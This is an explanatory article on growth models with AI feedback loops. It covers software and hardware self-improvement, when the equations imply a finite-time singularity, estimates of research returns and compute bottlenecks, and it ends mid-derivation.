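# AI Hardware and Software in Growth Models: When Their Feedback Produces a Singularity

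## What the models contain and what a singularity means in them

A growth model is a small set of equations describing how an economy's output changes as people save, build machines and discover better techniques. Economists have begun to include artificial intelligence in these models because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI systems. Better software gets more work out of every chip, which speeds up software research and raises the output that pays for more chips. Depending on how strong these effects are, growth in the model fades, settles at a steady rate, or reaches infinity on a definite date, which is called a singularity.

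Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, separate a technological channel, in which progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, from an economic one, in which higher output finances further research. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the two channels together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. For AI, the main arrows run like this:

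```
AI labour -> software research -> software -> AI labour
AI labour -> goods production -> output -> hardware stock -> AI labour
AI labour -> chip research -> hardware quality -> hardware stock -> AI labour
```

Each line is a loop, since it ends where it began.

### Chips, software and AI labour

A stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment, such as the water in a bath. A flow is what enters or leaves over a period. The hardware stock, $K_H$, is the installed quantity of AI computing capacity. Investment adds to it, and wear and obsolescence (depreciation) drain it:

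$$\frac{dK_H}{dt} = H I - \delta K_H$$

Here $I$ is the output that firms spend on chips, $\delta$ is the fraction of the stock lost each year, and $H$ is hardware quality, the amount of capacity a unit of investment buys. Suppose a firm starts the year with 100 units of capacity, loses 20 and buys 30, so it ends with 110. If chip research doubles $H$, the same spending buys 60 units and the firm ends with 140.

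Software, $S$, is the efficiency of AI algorithms, or how much useful work a given amount of computing does. It is also a stock. Economists call it nonrival because every data centre can run the same improved algorithm at once, whereas a chip can serve only one data centre at a time. Copying the algorithm also costs almost nothing.

AI labour, $C = K_H \times S$, is the amount of human-equivalent work that AI can do. It equals capacity multiplied by the work done per unit of capacity. If a million units of capacity each do the work of two people, AI labour is two million. Doubling either the chips or the software doubles AI labour, and doubling both quadruples it. This multiplication is much of the reason that the hardware and software stocks are more explosive together than either is alone.

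Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, models AI labour using the same product. He cautions that the number of workers in such a model can change but their intelligence is fixed, so it describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Ord considers it something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

Hardware and software have both been improving fast enough that a model needs to include both. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing needed to train a model to a given performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. These rates imply that the computing stock grows about 3.3-fold a year and training efficiency about threefold. If the gains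 in training efficiency carried over fully to running the models, AI labour would be growing roughly tenfold a year.

### From inputs to output

A production function is a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The form that recurs throughout this literature is Cobb–Douglas, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a fixed power. With ordinary capital $K$ (buildings, machines) and human labour $L$, a standard version is

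$$Y = K^{1/3} L^{2/3}$$

With 8 units of capital and 27 of labour, output is 2 × 9 = 18. One percent more labour raises output by about two-thirds of a percent. If firms compete for workers, they bid wages up to what an extra worker adds, so the total wage bill is two-thirds of output, or 12 of the 18. This fraction is called the labour share, and under Cobb–Douglas it equals the exponent on labour. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the historical capital share in developed countries at about one third, which leaves two-thirds for labour.

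Automation moves part of labour's exponent to machines. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, starts from a model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which production consists of many tasks, and capital can replace labour in a task once someone has automated it. Let the automated share $f_Y$ be the fraction of labour tasks in goods production that AI does. If $f_Y$ is 20%, labour's exponent of 0.67 splits into 0.13 on AI labour and 0.53 on human labour. Doubling AI labour then raises output by just under 10%. The corresponding automated shares are $f_S$ in software research, $f_H$ in chip research and $f_A$ in all other research.

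Cobb–Douglas makes a strong assumption about how easily one input replaces another, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of one input falls by 10% relative to another's. If the elasticity is one half, buyers raise its relative quantity by about 5%, so its share of spending falls. If the elasticity is two, they raise it by about 20%, and its share rises. Cobb–Douglas assumes an elasticity of exactly one, so the shares never change. The lowest possible elasticity is zero, which Trammell and Korinek illustrate with bicycle frames and wheels. Ten frames and twenty wheels make ten bicycles, and adding another twenty wheels makes no more. Whether AI labour is closer to this case or to Cobb–Douglas matters a great deal, because the scarcer input limits output when the elasticity is below one.

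Saving turns part of this year's output into capital for next year. An economy with capital of 300 and output of 100 might save 21% of its output and lose 5% of its capital each year. It then invests 21 and loses 15, so its capital grows by 6, or 2%. If the effective supply of labour also grows by 2%, because workers become more productive, output grows by 2% as well, and the economy gets slightly larger but keeps the same proportions. Economists call this balanced growth, a path on which every quantity grows at a constant percentage rate.

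Saving alone cannot keep such an economy growing, because capital has diminishing returns. With an exponent of one third, doubling capital raises output by only 26%, which leaves less output per unit of capital to invest in the next round. In the standard model, growth continues only because technology improves. AI weakens the diminishing returns because firms can accumulate AI labour by investing, which they cannot do with human labour. Automation therefore raises the combined exponent on the inputs that investment can increase.

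Improving the technology takes research, and research has its own diminishing returns. For software, with research effort $R$, the usual equation (up to a constant) is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = R^{\lambda} S^{1-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much is lost when more researchers work at the same time. At $\lambda$ = 1 nothing is lost, while at $\lambda$ = 0.5 doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At $\beta$ = 1, making software twice as good halves the percentage growth from the same research effort. The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ gives the returns to research, the long-run percentage rise in a technology from a 1% rise in effort. With $\lambda$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 1, research effort has to grow by 4% a year to keep the technology growing by 2%.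 Ord uses $r$ for a different quantity, the exponent in a one-variable growth equation.

### The one-variable growth equation

Most of what a feedback loop can do already appears in an equation with a single quantity $x$, which may stand for technology or for AI labour:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^{1+\varepsilon}$$

Dividing both sides by $x$ shows that the percentage growth rate is $x^{\varepsilon}$. The sign of $\varepsilon$ therefore settles whether growth slows down, holds steady or speeds up as $x$ gets larger. At $\varepsilon$ = 0 the solution is the exponential $x = x_0 e^{t}$, where $x_0$ is the starting value. For any other $\varepsilon$, moving all the $x$ terms to one side and integrating gives

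$$x(t) = \left(x_0^{-\varepsilon} - \varepsilon t\right)^{-1/\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is negative, the bracket grows with time and $x$ rises like a power of $t$, ever more slowly in percentage terms. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the bracket shrinks and hits zero at the date

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\varepsilon x_0^{\varepsilon}}$$

$x$ passes every finite level before that date. This is a finite-time blow-up, or singularity, and the curve leading up to it is a hyperbola.

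Since $x_0^{\varepsilon}$ is just the growth rate at the start, the blow-up date is one divided by $\varepsilon$ times the initial growth rate. A constant in front of the equation changes only the unit of time, so the cases are easy to compare if each starts at $x$ = 1 with growth of 10% a year:

| $\varepsilon$ | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 19 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
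| 0 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 16 | 400 | infinite |

In the bottom row, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9. Each doubling takes the same fraction of the previous one's time, so infinitely many fit into 20 years. In the middle row, every doubling takes 6.9 years, so no finite period can contain infinitely many.

The blow-up can be far off even when $\varepsilon$ is positive. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 and the same initial growth of 10%, it comes after 200 years, and for the first couple of decades the path is hard to tell from an exponential. Davidson and colleagues also note that in their larger model, near the threshold, output may take many decades to diverge.

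### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential, which happens when its percentage rate rises without limit. In the equation above, all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity, but Ord shows that this is because the equation uses powers of $x$. For a general equation $dx/dt = f(x)$, the time needed to climb from the starting value to infinity is the integral of $1/f(x)$, which adds up the times needed for each small gain. A singularity requires this integral to be finite, and it is infinite when $f(x) = x \log x$. The growth rate is then $\log x$, which rises by a fixed amount with each doubling, so the $n$th doubling takes a time roughly proportional to $1/n$, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. The result is a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every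 date.

Ord gives a simple example of growth that accelerates without reaching a singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued indefinitely, growth would take the form $e^{0.05t^2}$. This pattern could be mistaken for hyperbolic growth, which does reach a singularity.

Aghion and colleagues draw the same distinction, using labels that later authors have adopted. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at any point in time, while in a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines do every task in goods production, so that output is $Y = AK$, where $A$ is the level of technology and $K$ is the capital stock. Output then grows at the rate $g + sA - \delta$, where $g$ is the growth rate of technology, $s$ the saving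 rate and $\delta$ the depreciation rate. With technology growth of 2%, saving of 20%, depreciation of 5% and an initial $A$ of 0.4, output growth starts at 5% a year. It reaches 13% after 35 years, when $A$ has doubled, and 29% after 70 years.

In their example of a Type II singularity, automation extends to research itself. Capital growth then speeds up technology growth, which in turn speeds up capital growth. This leads to a blow-up if existing ideas make new ones easier to find. When automation is partial and two stocks feed each other, the condition is more subtle, and modellers summarise it with a loop gain, $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ exceeds one, each round of feedback amplifies the last.

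The labels help in reading older work, which uses "singularity" for both types. Aghion and colleagues read the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge as predicting a Type II explosion, and say the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the singularity at around 2045, seems to have meant Type I.

### Good's argument and the economists' reply

The idea of a self-amplifying machine long predates these models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

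The economists accept the premise but question the last step. Suppose each machine does design a better successor, but the successive improvements are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, because the easiest gains are made first. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good supposed, but none is more than 2.4 times as good as the first. Self-improvement creates the feedback in the equation, but the sign of $\varepsilon$ depends on whether better researchers arrive faster than the remaining problems get harder.

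AI might change that balance, depending on why ideas get harder to find. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons. One is the burden of knowledge, which means that people have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier. An AI that can absorb far more of what is known may escape this burden. The other is fishing out, which means that the best ideas have already been found. AI may be a better fisherman, they write, but "it would not change what is in the pond." If fishing out is the main cause, an AI researcher faces the same diminishing returns as a human one.

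Aghion and colleagues note that even if machine intelligence exploded, output would follow only if that intelligence could also raise productivity in the physical tasks that production requires. The 2023 version of Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* places even more emphasis on production. It argues that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth on its own, while automating research, so that machines can improve themselves, would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. This nearly reverses Good's emphasis and is a good reason for a model to track chips and output as well as algorithms.

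### Where the equations stop applying

One can use these models without expecting an infinite economy. Trammell and Korinek say that basic physics rules out both a Type II explosion and everlasting exponential growth. They think growth could resemble such a path for some time, until land, energy or some other limit begins to bind. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects $x$ actually to reach infinity. He compares these singularities to those in physics, which mark where a theory fails and some unmodelled effect must take over. Actual growth must therefore depart from the model's path before the date $t^*$.

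One such deadline passed in November 2026. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to 24 historical estimates of human population and calculated that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two millennia, as Shendruk (2026) recounts in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. On the fitted curve, it would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The curve matched actual population until the 1990s, but not after that. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe population would become infinite, and Rocha (2026) notes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the paper itself suggested social, biological or ecological limits would hold population in check.

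The hyperbola kept fitting for about one doubling, or 30 years, beyond its data. Whether a hyperbola for AI would last for more doublings depends on how far away the limits are. Ord defends such models by arguing that if AI capability levels off only many orders of magnitude above its starting point, a hyperbola that fits for a short time could still describe most of the rise. But the equations don't specify where capability levels off. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. If the assumptions held, some omitted limit would have to bind within that time, but the simulation doesn't show how much growth would come first.

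## Software that improves software on a fixed stock of chips

Three feedback loops run through AI labour, and only the one through software research can operate without new physical equipment. A laboratory can run a better algorithm on its existing chips almost at once, whereas adding chips requires factories, power and money. Economists therefore often study this loop alone. They hold the hardware stock constant, assume AI does all the software research, and ask whether growth still explodes. If it does, slow chip production would not be enough to prevent a singularity.

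### The condition r > 1

With $E$ for research effort, the research equation for software is $dS/dt = E^{\lambda} S^{1-\beta}$. When AI does all the research, effort is simply AI labour, $E = K_H \times S$. (If only a constant fraction of AI labour works on research, a constant changes and nothing else does.) Putting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = K_H^{\lambda} S^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

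so the percentage growth rate is $K_H^{\lambda} S^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling of software doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by $2^{\lambda}$. The remaining ideas are also harder to find, which divides percentage growth by $2^{\beta}$. Growth accelerates exactly when the first effect is the larger, that is, when $\lambda > \beta$. As long as $\beta$ is positive, this is the same as $r = \lambda/\beta > 1$. The difference $\lambda - \beta$ is the $\varepsilon$ of the one-variable equation, so an $r$ above one also means a singularity.

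The chips affect software growth only through the constant $K_H^{\lambda}$. With $\lambda$ = 0.75, doubling the hardware stock once makes software grow 68% faster at any given level of $S$ but cannot turn slowing growth into accelerating growth.

Ord's $r$ is the whole exponent on $S$ in the last equation, $1 + \lambda - \beta$. It is easy to confuse with the returns to research because both cross one when $\lambda = \beta$, but the two usually differ at other values. With $\lambda$ = 0.75 and $\beta$ = 0.5, the returns to research are 1.5 and Ord's $r$ is 1.25.

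Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the same condition. If $S$ measures how efficiently a trained model runs, doubling $S$ doubles AI labour, since a laboratory can then run twice as many copies. But they note that existing estimates of $r$ for AI use training efficiency, the computing needed to train a model to a given performance. Gains in training efficiency produce a more capable model rather than more copies. The condition applies to these estimates only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to those gains, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

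### Two worked cases

When $\lambda$ = 0.75 and $\beta$ = 0.5, the growth rate is proportional to $S^{0.25}$, so each doubling of software takes 16% less time than the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes 0.84 years, the third takes 0.71, and the infinite series adds up to 6.3 years. The first ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, take 5.2 years, and the infinitely many that follow take the remaining 1.1.

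Now let $\lambda$ = 0.7 and $\beta$ = 1. The growth rate is proportional to $S^{-0.3}$, and each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. The first ten doublings take 30 years, and the tenth takes six and a half of those. Software still improves without limit, but its level remains finite at every date.

Eth and Davidson give a version of this arithmetic without exponents in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the two researchers need three months, the four that follow need four and a half, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one again takes 50% more than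 the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the whole infinite series takes eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the work needed for each doubling is less than twice the work needed for the last.

Software can still improve a lot in a fizzle. Forethought considers a case where $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes software about 30 times better within a year. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% in the example above, although $r$ is 0.7 in both. Forethought leaves out the loss from researchers working at the same time, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ = 1, so $\beta$ has to be 1.43 to keep $r$ at 0.7. This widens the difference between the exponents, which determines how quickly growth speeds up or slows down,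 while their ratio determines which of the two happens.

### Estimates of r

So far humans have done most of the research behind the available data, so the estimates rest on human effort and assume that AI effort would have the same returns. The simplest method uses the fact that software can grow at a constant rate only if rising effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That requires $\lambda g_E = \beta g_S$, where $g_E$ and $g_S$ are the growth rates of effort and software, and therefore

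$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_S}{g_E}$$

If software efficiency grows by 30% a year while effort grows by 20%, $r$ is 1.5.

Separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$ is much harder. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show why with American data on productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014. The two series are so closely correlated (0.974) that 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. So even with a decent estimate of $r$, there may be no useful estimate of how fast growth would accelerate.

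Chess gives cleaner data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program that its developers have updated frequently since 2013. Erdil and colleagues converted its gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency, counting about 100 rating points as a doubling. They measured effort by the number of tests per day on the project's shared testing platform. Their best fit has $\lambda$ = 0.39, $\beta$ = 0.48 and $r$ = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 on $r$, so $r$ is just over one standard error below 1. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that each doubling would take 6% longer than the last, so progress would slow very gradually. But testing a chess program mostly takes computing, so the estimate reflects the returns to running more experiments at least as much as the returns to having more researchers.

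For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of researchers and found a 90% interval for $r$ of 0.82 to 2.42. Forethought gives the median as 1.4 and lists central values of 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The logic-solver estimate may have little bearing on frontier AI.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the method to language models. They measured effort by the number of papers in a field and compared its growth with the average improvement in training efficiency. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Only the 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, excludes one, and it does so narrowly. The intervals for the other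 two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

Chan and colleagues used these numbers to project software progress after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, software progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. By the same arithmetic, the singularity comes at 19 months. However, a $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers working at the same time helped each other more than they duplicated each other's work. Ho and Whitfill consider exponents above one unrealistic and hope that the ratio $r$ is more reliable than either exponent. Halving both exponents leaves $r$ unchanged, but the tenfold acceleration then takes about 32 months.

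Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. The company's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting computing at two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending, gives effort growth of about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of effort growth gives an $r$ of about 0.95. Using a laboratory's own inputs instead of papers halves the estimate for language models, which takes it from above the threshold to below it.

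The newest estimate is almost the same. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put the growth of training efficiency, laboratory staff and computing at threefold a year each, which makes $r$ equal to one. They use this value in a wider test of whether the loop already sustains itself. The estimate of $r$ is sensitive to the figure for software progress. They also cite estimates of tenfold a year for all software improvements together and 2.5-fold for the first stage of training at frontier scale, which would put $r$ at 2.1 and 0.83 with the same figure for effort.

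| Source | Software | Measure of effort | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | Tests run | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Researchers | 1.4 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three fields of AI | Papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and computing | About 0.95 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Laboratories' staff and computing | About 1 |
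| Forethought | AI software in general | Judgement from several sources | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with hardware fixed |

The last row depends the most on judgement. Forethought raises the historical estimates because they mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better use of tools, and because new capabilities may be worth more than efficiency gains. It suggests that each of these could raise $r$ by up to a factor of two. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, since all the historical progress happened while computing was growing fast.

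I would not average these rows.

 They measure different kinds of effort, and the gap between 1.9 and 0.95 for the same software comes from that difference.

### Why laboratories' research effort is hard to measure

Any count of research effort in one field or company leaves out outside work that contributed ideas. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique called residual connections that owes much to computer vision, so a count of language papers omits part of the effort behind it. A count of OpenAI's staff similarly omits academic research. Ho and Whitfill expect that including universities would raise $r$, because universities' staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than the laboratories'. But they also note that outside ideas may contribute little if they fail at the scale of frontier models.

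Laboratories keep most of the figures that would settle the matter private. Headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems for research, the part of effort that is changing fastest. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Dividing software progress by the growth of human staff now credits people with work that AI did, which makes the estimate of $r$ too high. Total research spending would include both, but converting dollars into effort requires a price index, and no standard index suits a budget in which computing gets cheaper every year while wages do not.

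Growth in computing also distorts the measure of software progress. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer brings large gains when there is a lot of computing for training and relatively small gains when there is little. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have depended on more chips, in which case $r$ would be lower on a fixed stock. Another problem is that economists have checked the research equation against inputs that grow by a few percent a year, while automation could multiply those inputs by thousands. The equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that a large enough workforce could produce any amount of progress in an arbitrarily short time.

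### Compute for experiments

AI research takes compute as well as thought, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. On a fixed stock of chips, better software increases the number of AI researchers but not the compute available for their experiments. In the simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, research labour rises in proportion to software while compute for experiments stays constant.

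How much it matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. Suppose that research needs them in fixed proportions, so that each researcher must have a certain amount of computing to get anything done. Once there are enough researchers to use all the experimental computing, more of them add nothing. Effort stays constant, and the research equation becomes

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \text{constant} \times S^{1-\beta}$$

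The growth rate now falls in proportion to $S^{-\beta}$. At $\beta$ = 1, software improves by the same absolute amount every year, as it would with a constant staff of human researchers. The feedback loop has stopped, and a high $r$ cannot restart it as long as ideas get harder to find.

A fixed stock of chips limits research less under Cobb–Douglas production. If computing has an exponent of two-thirds and research labour one third, doubling labour raises effort by 26%. Effort then rises only with the cube root of software, and acceleration requires $\lambda/3 > \beta$, or $r > 3$. Ho and Whitfill take the two-thirds from OpenAI's 2024 budget, in which computing made up between 59% and 75% of research spending, depending on what one includes. Their central estimates of $r$ are all below three, too low for acceleration.

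Between these cases lies a family of production functions with a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights, and with experimental computing $K_X$ and research labour $L_S$ both starting at one, effort is

$$E = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} K_X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2} L_S^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

and the elasticity is $1/(1-\rho)$. If $\rho$ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and effort can never exceed $2^{-1/\rho}$ times its starting level. At $\rho$ = −0.2, where the elasticity is 0.83, the ceiling is 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses this value of $\rho$ and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. At an elasticity of one half, the ceiling is 2. Any elasticity below one rules out a singularity here, but a ceiling of 30 would still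 leave room for decades of progress at the present pace within a year or two, if ideas did not get harder too quickly.

### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their model, the condition for explosive growth is $\lambda > \beta$ when the elasticity is above one. When it is exactly one, $\lambda$ is scaled down by labour's exponent, as in the Cobb–Douglas case. When it is below one, growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, and in that case a constant human staff could also produce an explosion.

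They inferred the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing from how laboratories respond to prices. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money will shift towards computing, and the shift will be larger if the elasticity is higher. Using data on staff, wages, chip rental prices and training runs from 2014 to 2024, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. If that estimate is right, researchers and computing can easily replace each other, and the fixed stock of chips is no obstacle.

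They then assumed that researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of a frontier training run, rather than a certain quantity of computing. Frontier runs have grown so much that such an experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computing has become cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is within statistical error of zero, which would mean that the inputs are used in fixed proportions. Better algorithms do not relieve the shortage in this version either. Chan and colleagues explain that these improvements make experiments and frontier training more efficient by the same proportion, so the chips can support only the same number of frontier-sized experiments as before.

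Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second version, but the data behind it are particularly weak. They had no series for research computing, so they assumed it was the same constant multiple of training computing at every laboratory in every year. That comes close to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. Both estimates also assume that laboratories bought the best mix of inputs at market prices. But a company already doubling its staff every year may be unable to hire faster at any wage, and some laboratories get their computing through partnerships with investors rather than at the market price. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

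History provides some evidence against a very low elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers. Computing per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and if the two were strong complements in raw quantities, one of them should have become a hard limit long ago. This argument is weaker against the version with frontier-sized experiments, because frontier runs grew along with the computing available for research.

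Experiments may not have to be large. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing. Large numbers of AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need little computing to test. But past researchers could look for the easiest ideas at each new scale of computing, which isn't possible with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought concedes that diminishing returns might then be much steeper than the historical data imply.

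Laboratories could test this directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone produced nearly as much extra progress as doubling both, the outcome would depend almost entirely on $r$. If it produced almost none, software could not explode without more chips.

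## Hardware that pays for more and better hardware

A laboratory that needs more computing can buy more of the existing chips or wait for chips that do more for the same money. AI can help with both, which creates two feedback loops. In the chip-production loop, AI labour raises output, and part of the extra output buys more chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI does chip research, so each unit of investment buys more computing. The two loops have different thresholds. With fixed technology, chip production can at best sustain steady exponential growth, while chip research can make growth accelerate.

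### Buying chips out of output

If firms spend a fraction $a$ of output on AI chips, the hardware stock changes at the rate

$$\frac{dK_H}{dt} = a H Y - \delta K_H$$

Here the yearly chip budget $aY$ replaces the investment $I$ in the earlier equation. As before, $H$ is the capacity that each unit of money buys, and $\delta K_H$ is the capacity lost each year. Suppose output is 1,000 and firms spend 2% of it on chips. If each unit of money buys 3 units of capacity, they add 60 units a year. With a stock of 200 and a loss rate of 20%, they lose 40, so the stock grows by 20, or 10%.

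If output stays at 1,000, this growth soon ends. The firms still buy 60 units a year, but they lose more as the stock gets larger, and at 300 units the losses equal the purchases. Spending a larger fraction of output on chips raises this limit, but the fraction cannot go above 100%. The stock can keep growing only if $H$ or $Y$ does too.

AI labour can raise $Y$. Let AI do a share $f_Y$ of the labour tasks in goods production, and hold software, chip quality and all other technology fixed. Suppose also that firms buy chips and ordinary machines in constant proportions, so that both stocks grow together. With the usual exponents of one third on capital and two thirds on labour, 1% more of both kinds of machine raises output by $\alpha$ percent, where

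$$\alpha = \frac{1 + 2f_Y}{3}$$

Unless AI does everything, $\alpha$ is below one. When the stock of machines grows, output and therefore investment then grow by a smaller percentage, while losses grow by the same percentage as the stock. Losses eventually equal investment, and growth stops.

The table shows an economy that saves 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year (a low rate for chips). It starts with 8 units of capital and 2 units of output per worker, so investment just covers the losses. Then AI takes over some share of the labour tasks.

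| Labour tasks automated | Output at once | After 25 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 88 | 270 million |
| 100% | 8 | 340 | No limit |

Partial automation therefore raises output only once. With 90% of tasks automated, output initially grows by almost 12% a year, and the rise is so large and lasts so long that nobody living through it could tell it from permanent growth. The levels matter less than the pattern, because the starting assumption favors automation: each worker has 8 units of capital, and each unit can replace a worker in an automated task.

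Aghion and colleagues show that if other technology keeps improving, output per person grows in the long run at $g/(1-\alpha)$, where $g$ is the growth rate of that technology. With $g$ at 1%, automating 20% of labour tasks permanently raises long-run growth from 1.5% to about 1.9%, but growth does not keep accelerating.

### Full automation and Y = A·K

When AI does all the labour tasks, $\alpha$ equals one and the human workforce drops out of the equation. Output is $Y = AK$, where $K$ now covers chips and ordinary machines together and $A$ is the output per unit of capital. An economy that saves a fraction $s$ of its output has

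$$\frac{dK}{dt} = sAK - \delta K$$

so capital and output both grow at $sA - \delta$. In the bottom row of the table, $A$ is 1 and growth is 20% minus 5%, or 15% a year.

Doubling the machines doubles output, investment and depreciation, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. An economy of machines that build machines can therefore grow far faster than any economy has so far without its growth rate ever rising. If $sA$ is smaller than $\delta$, the economy shrinks because machines wear out faster than investment replaces them.

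Land or raw materials could keep the exponent on capital below one even if production needed no human labour. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) find that growth still becomes hyperbolic if part of output pays for research and the exponent on capital plus the returns to research exceeds one. They take the returns to research for the American economy to be about 0.32, so the exponent on capital would only need to exceed about 0.68.

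### How fast could a stock of digital workers grow?

The growth rate $sA - \delta$ depends on how much it costs to add an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 how low the cost would have to be for growth of 30% a year, roughly ten times the normal rate. Their model has constant technology, an exponent of 0.7 on workers (human or digital) and an exponent of 0.3 on other capital. Using American figures of 165 million workers and $70 trillion of capital, they found that the cost $\bar{c}$ of a digital worker must satisfy

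$$\bar{c} \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

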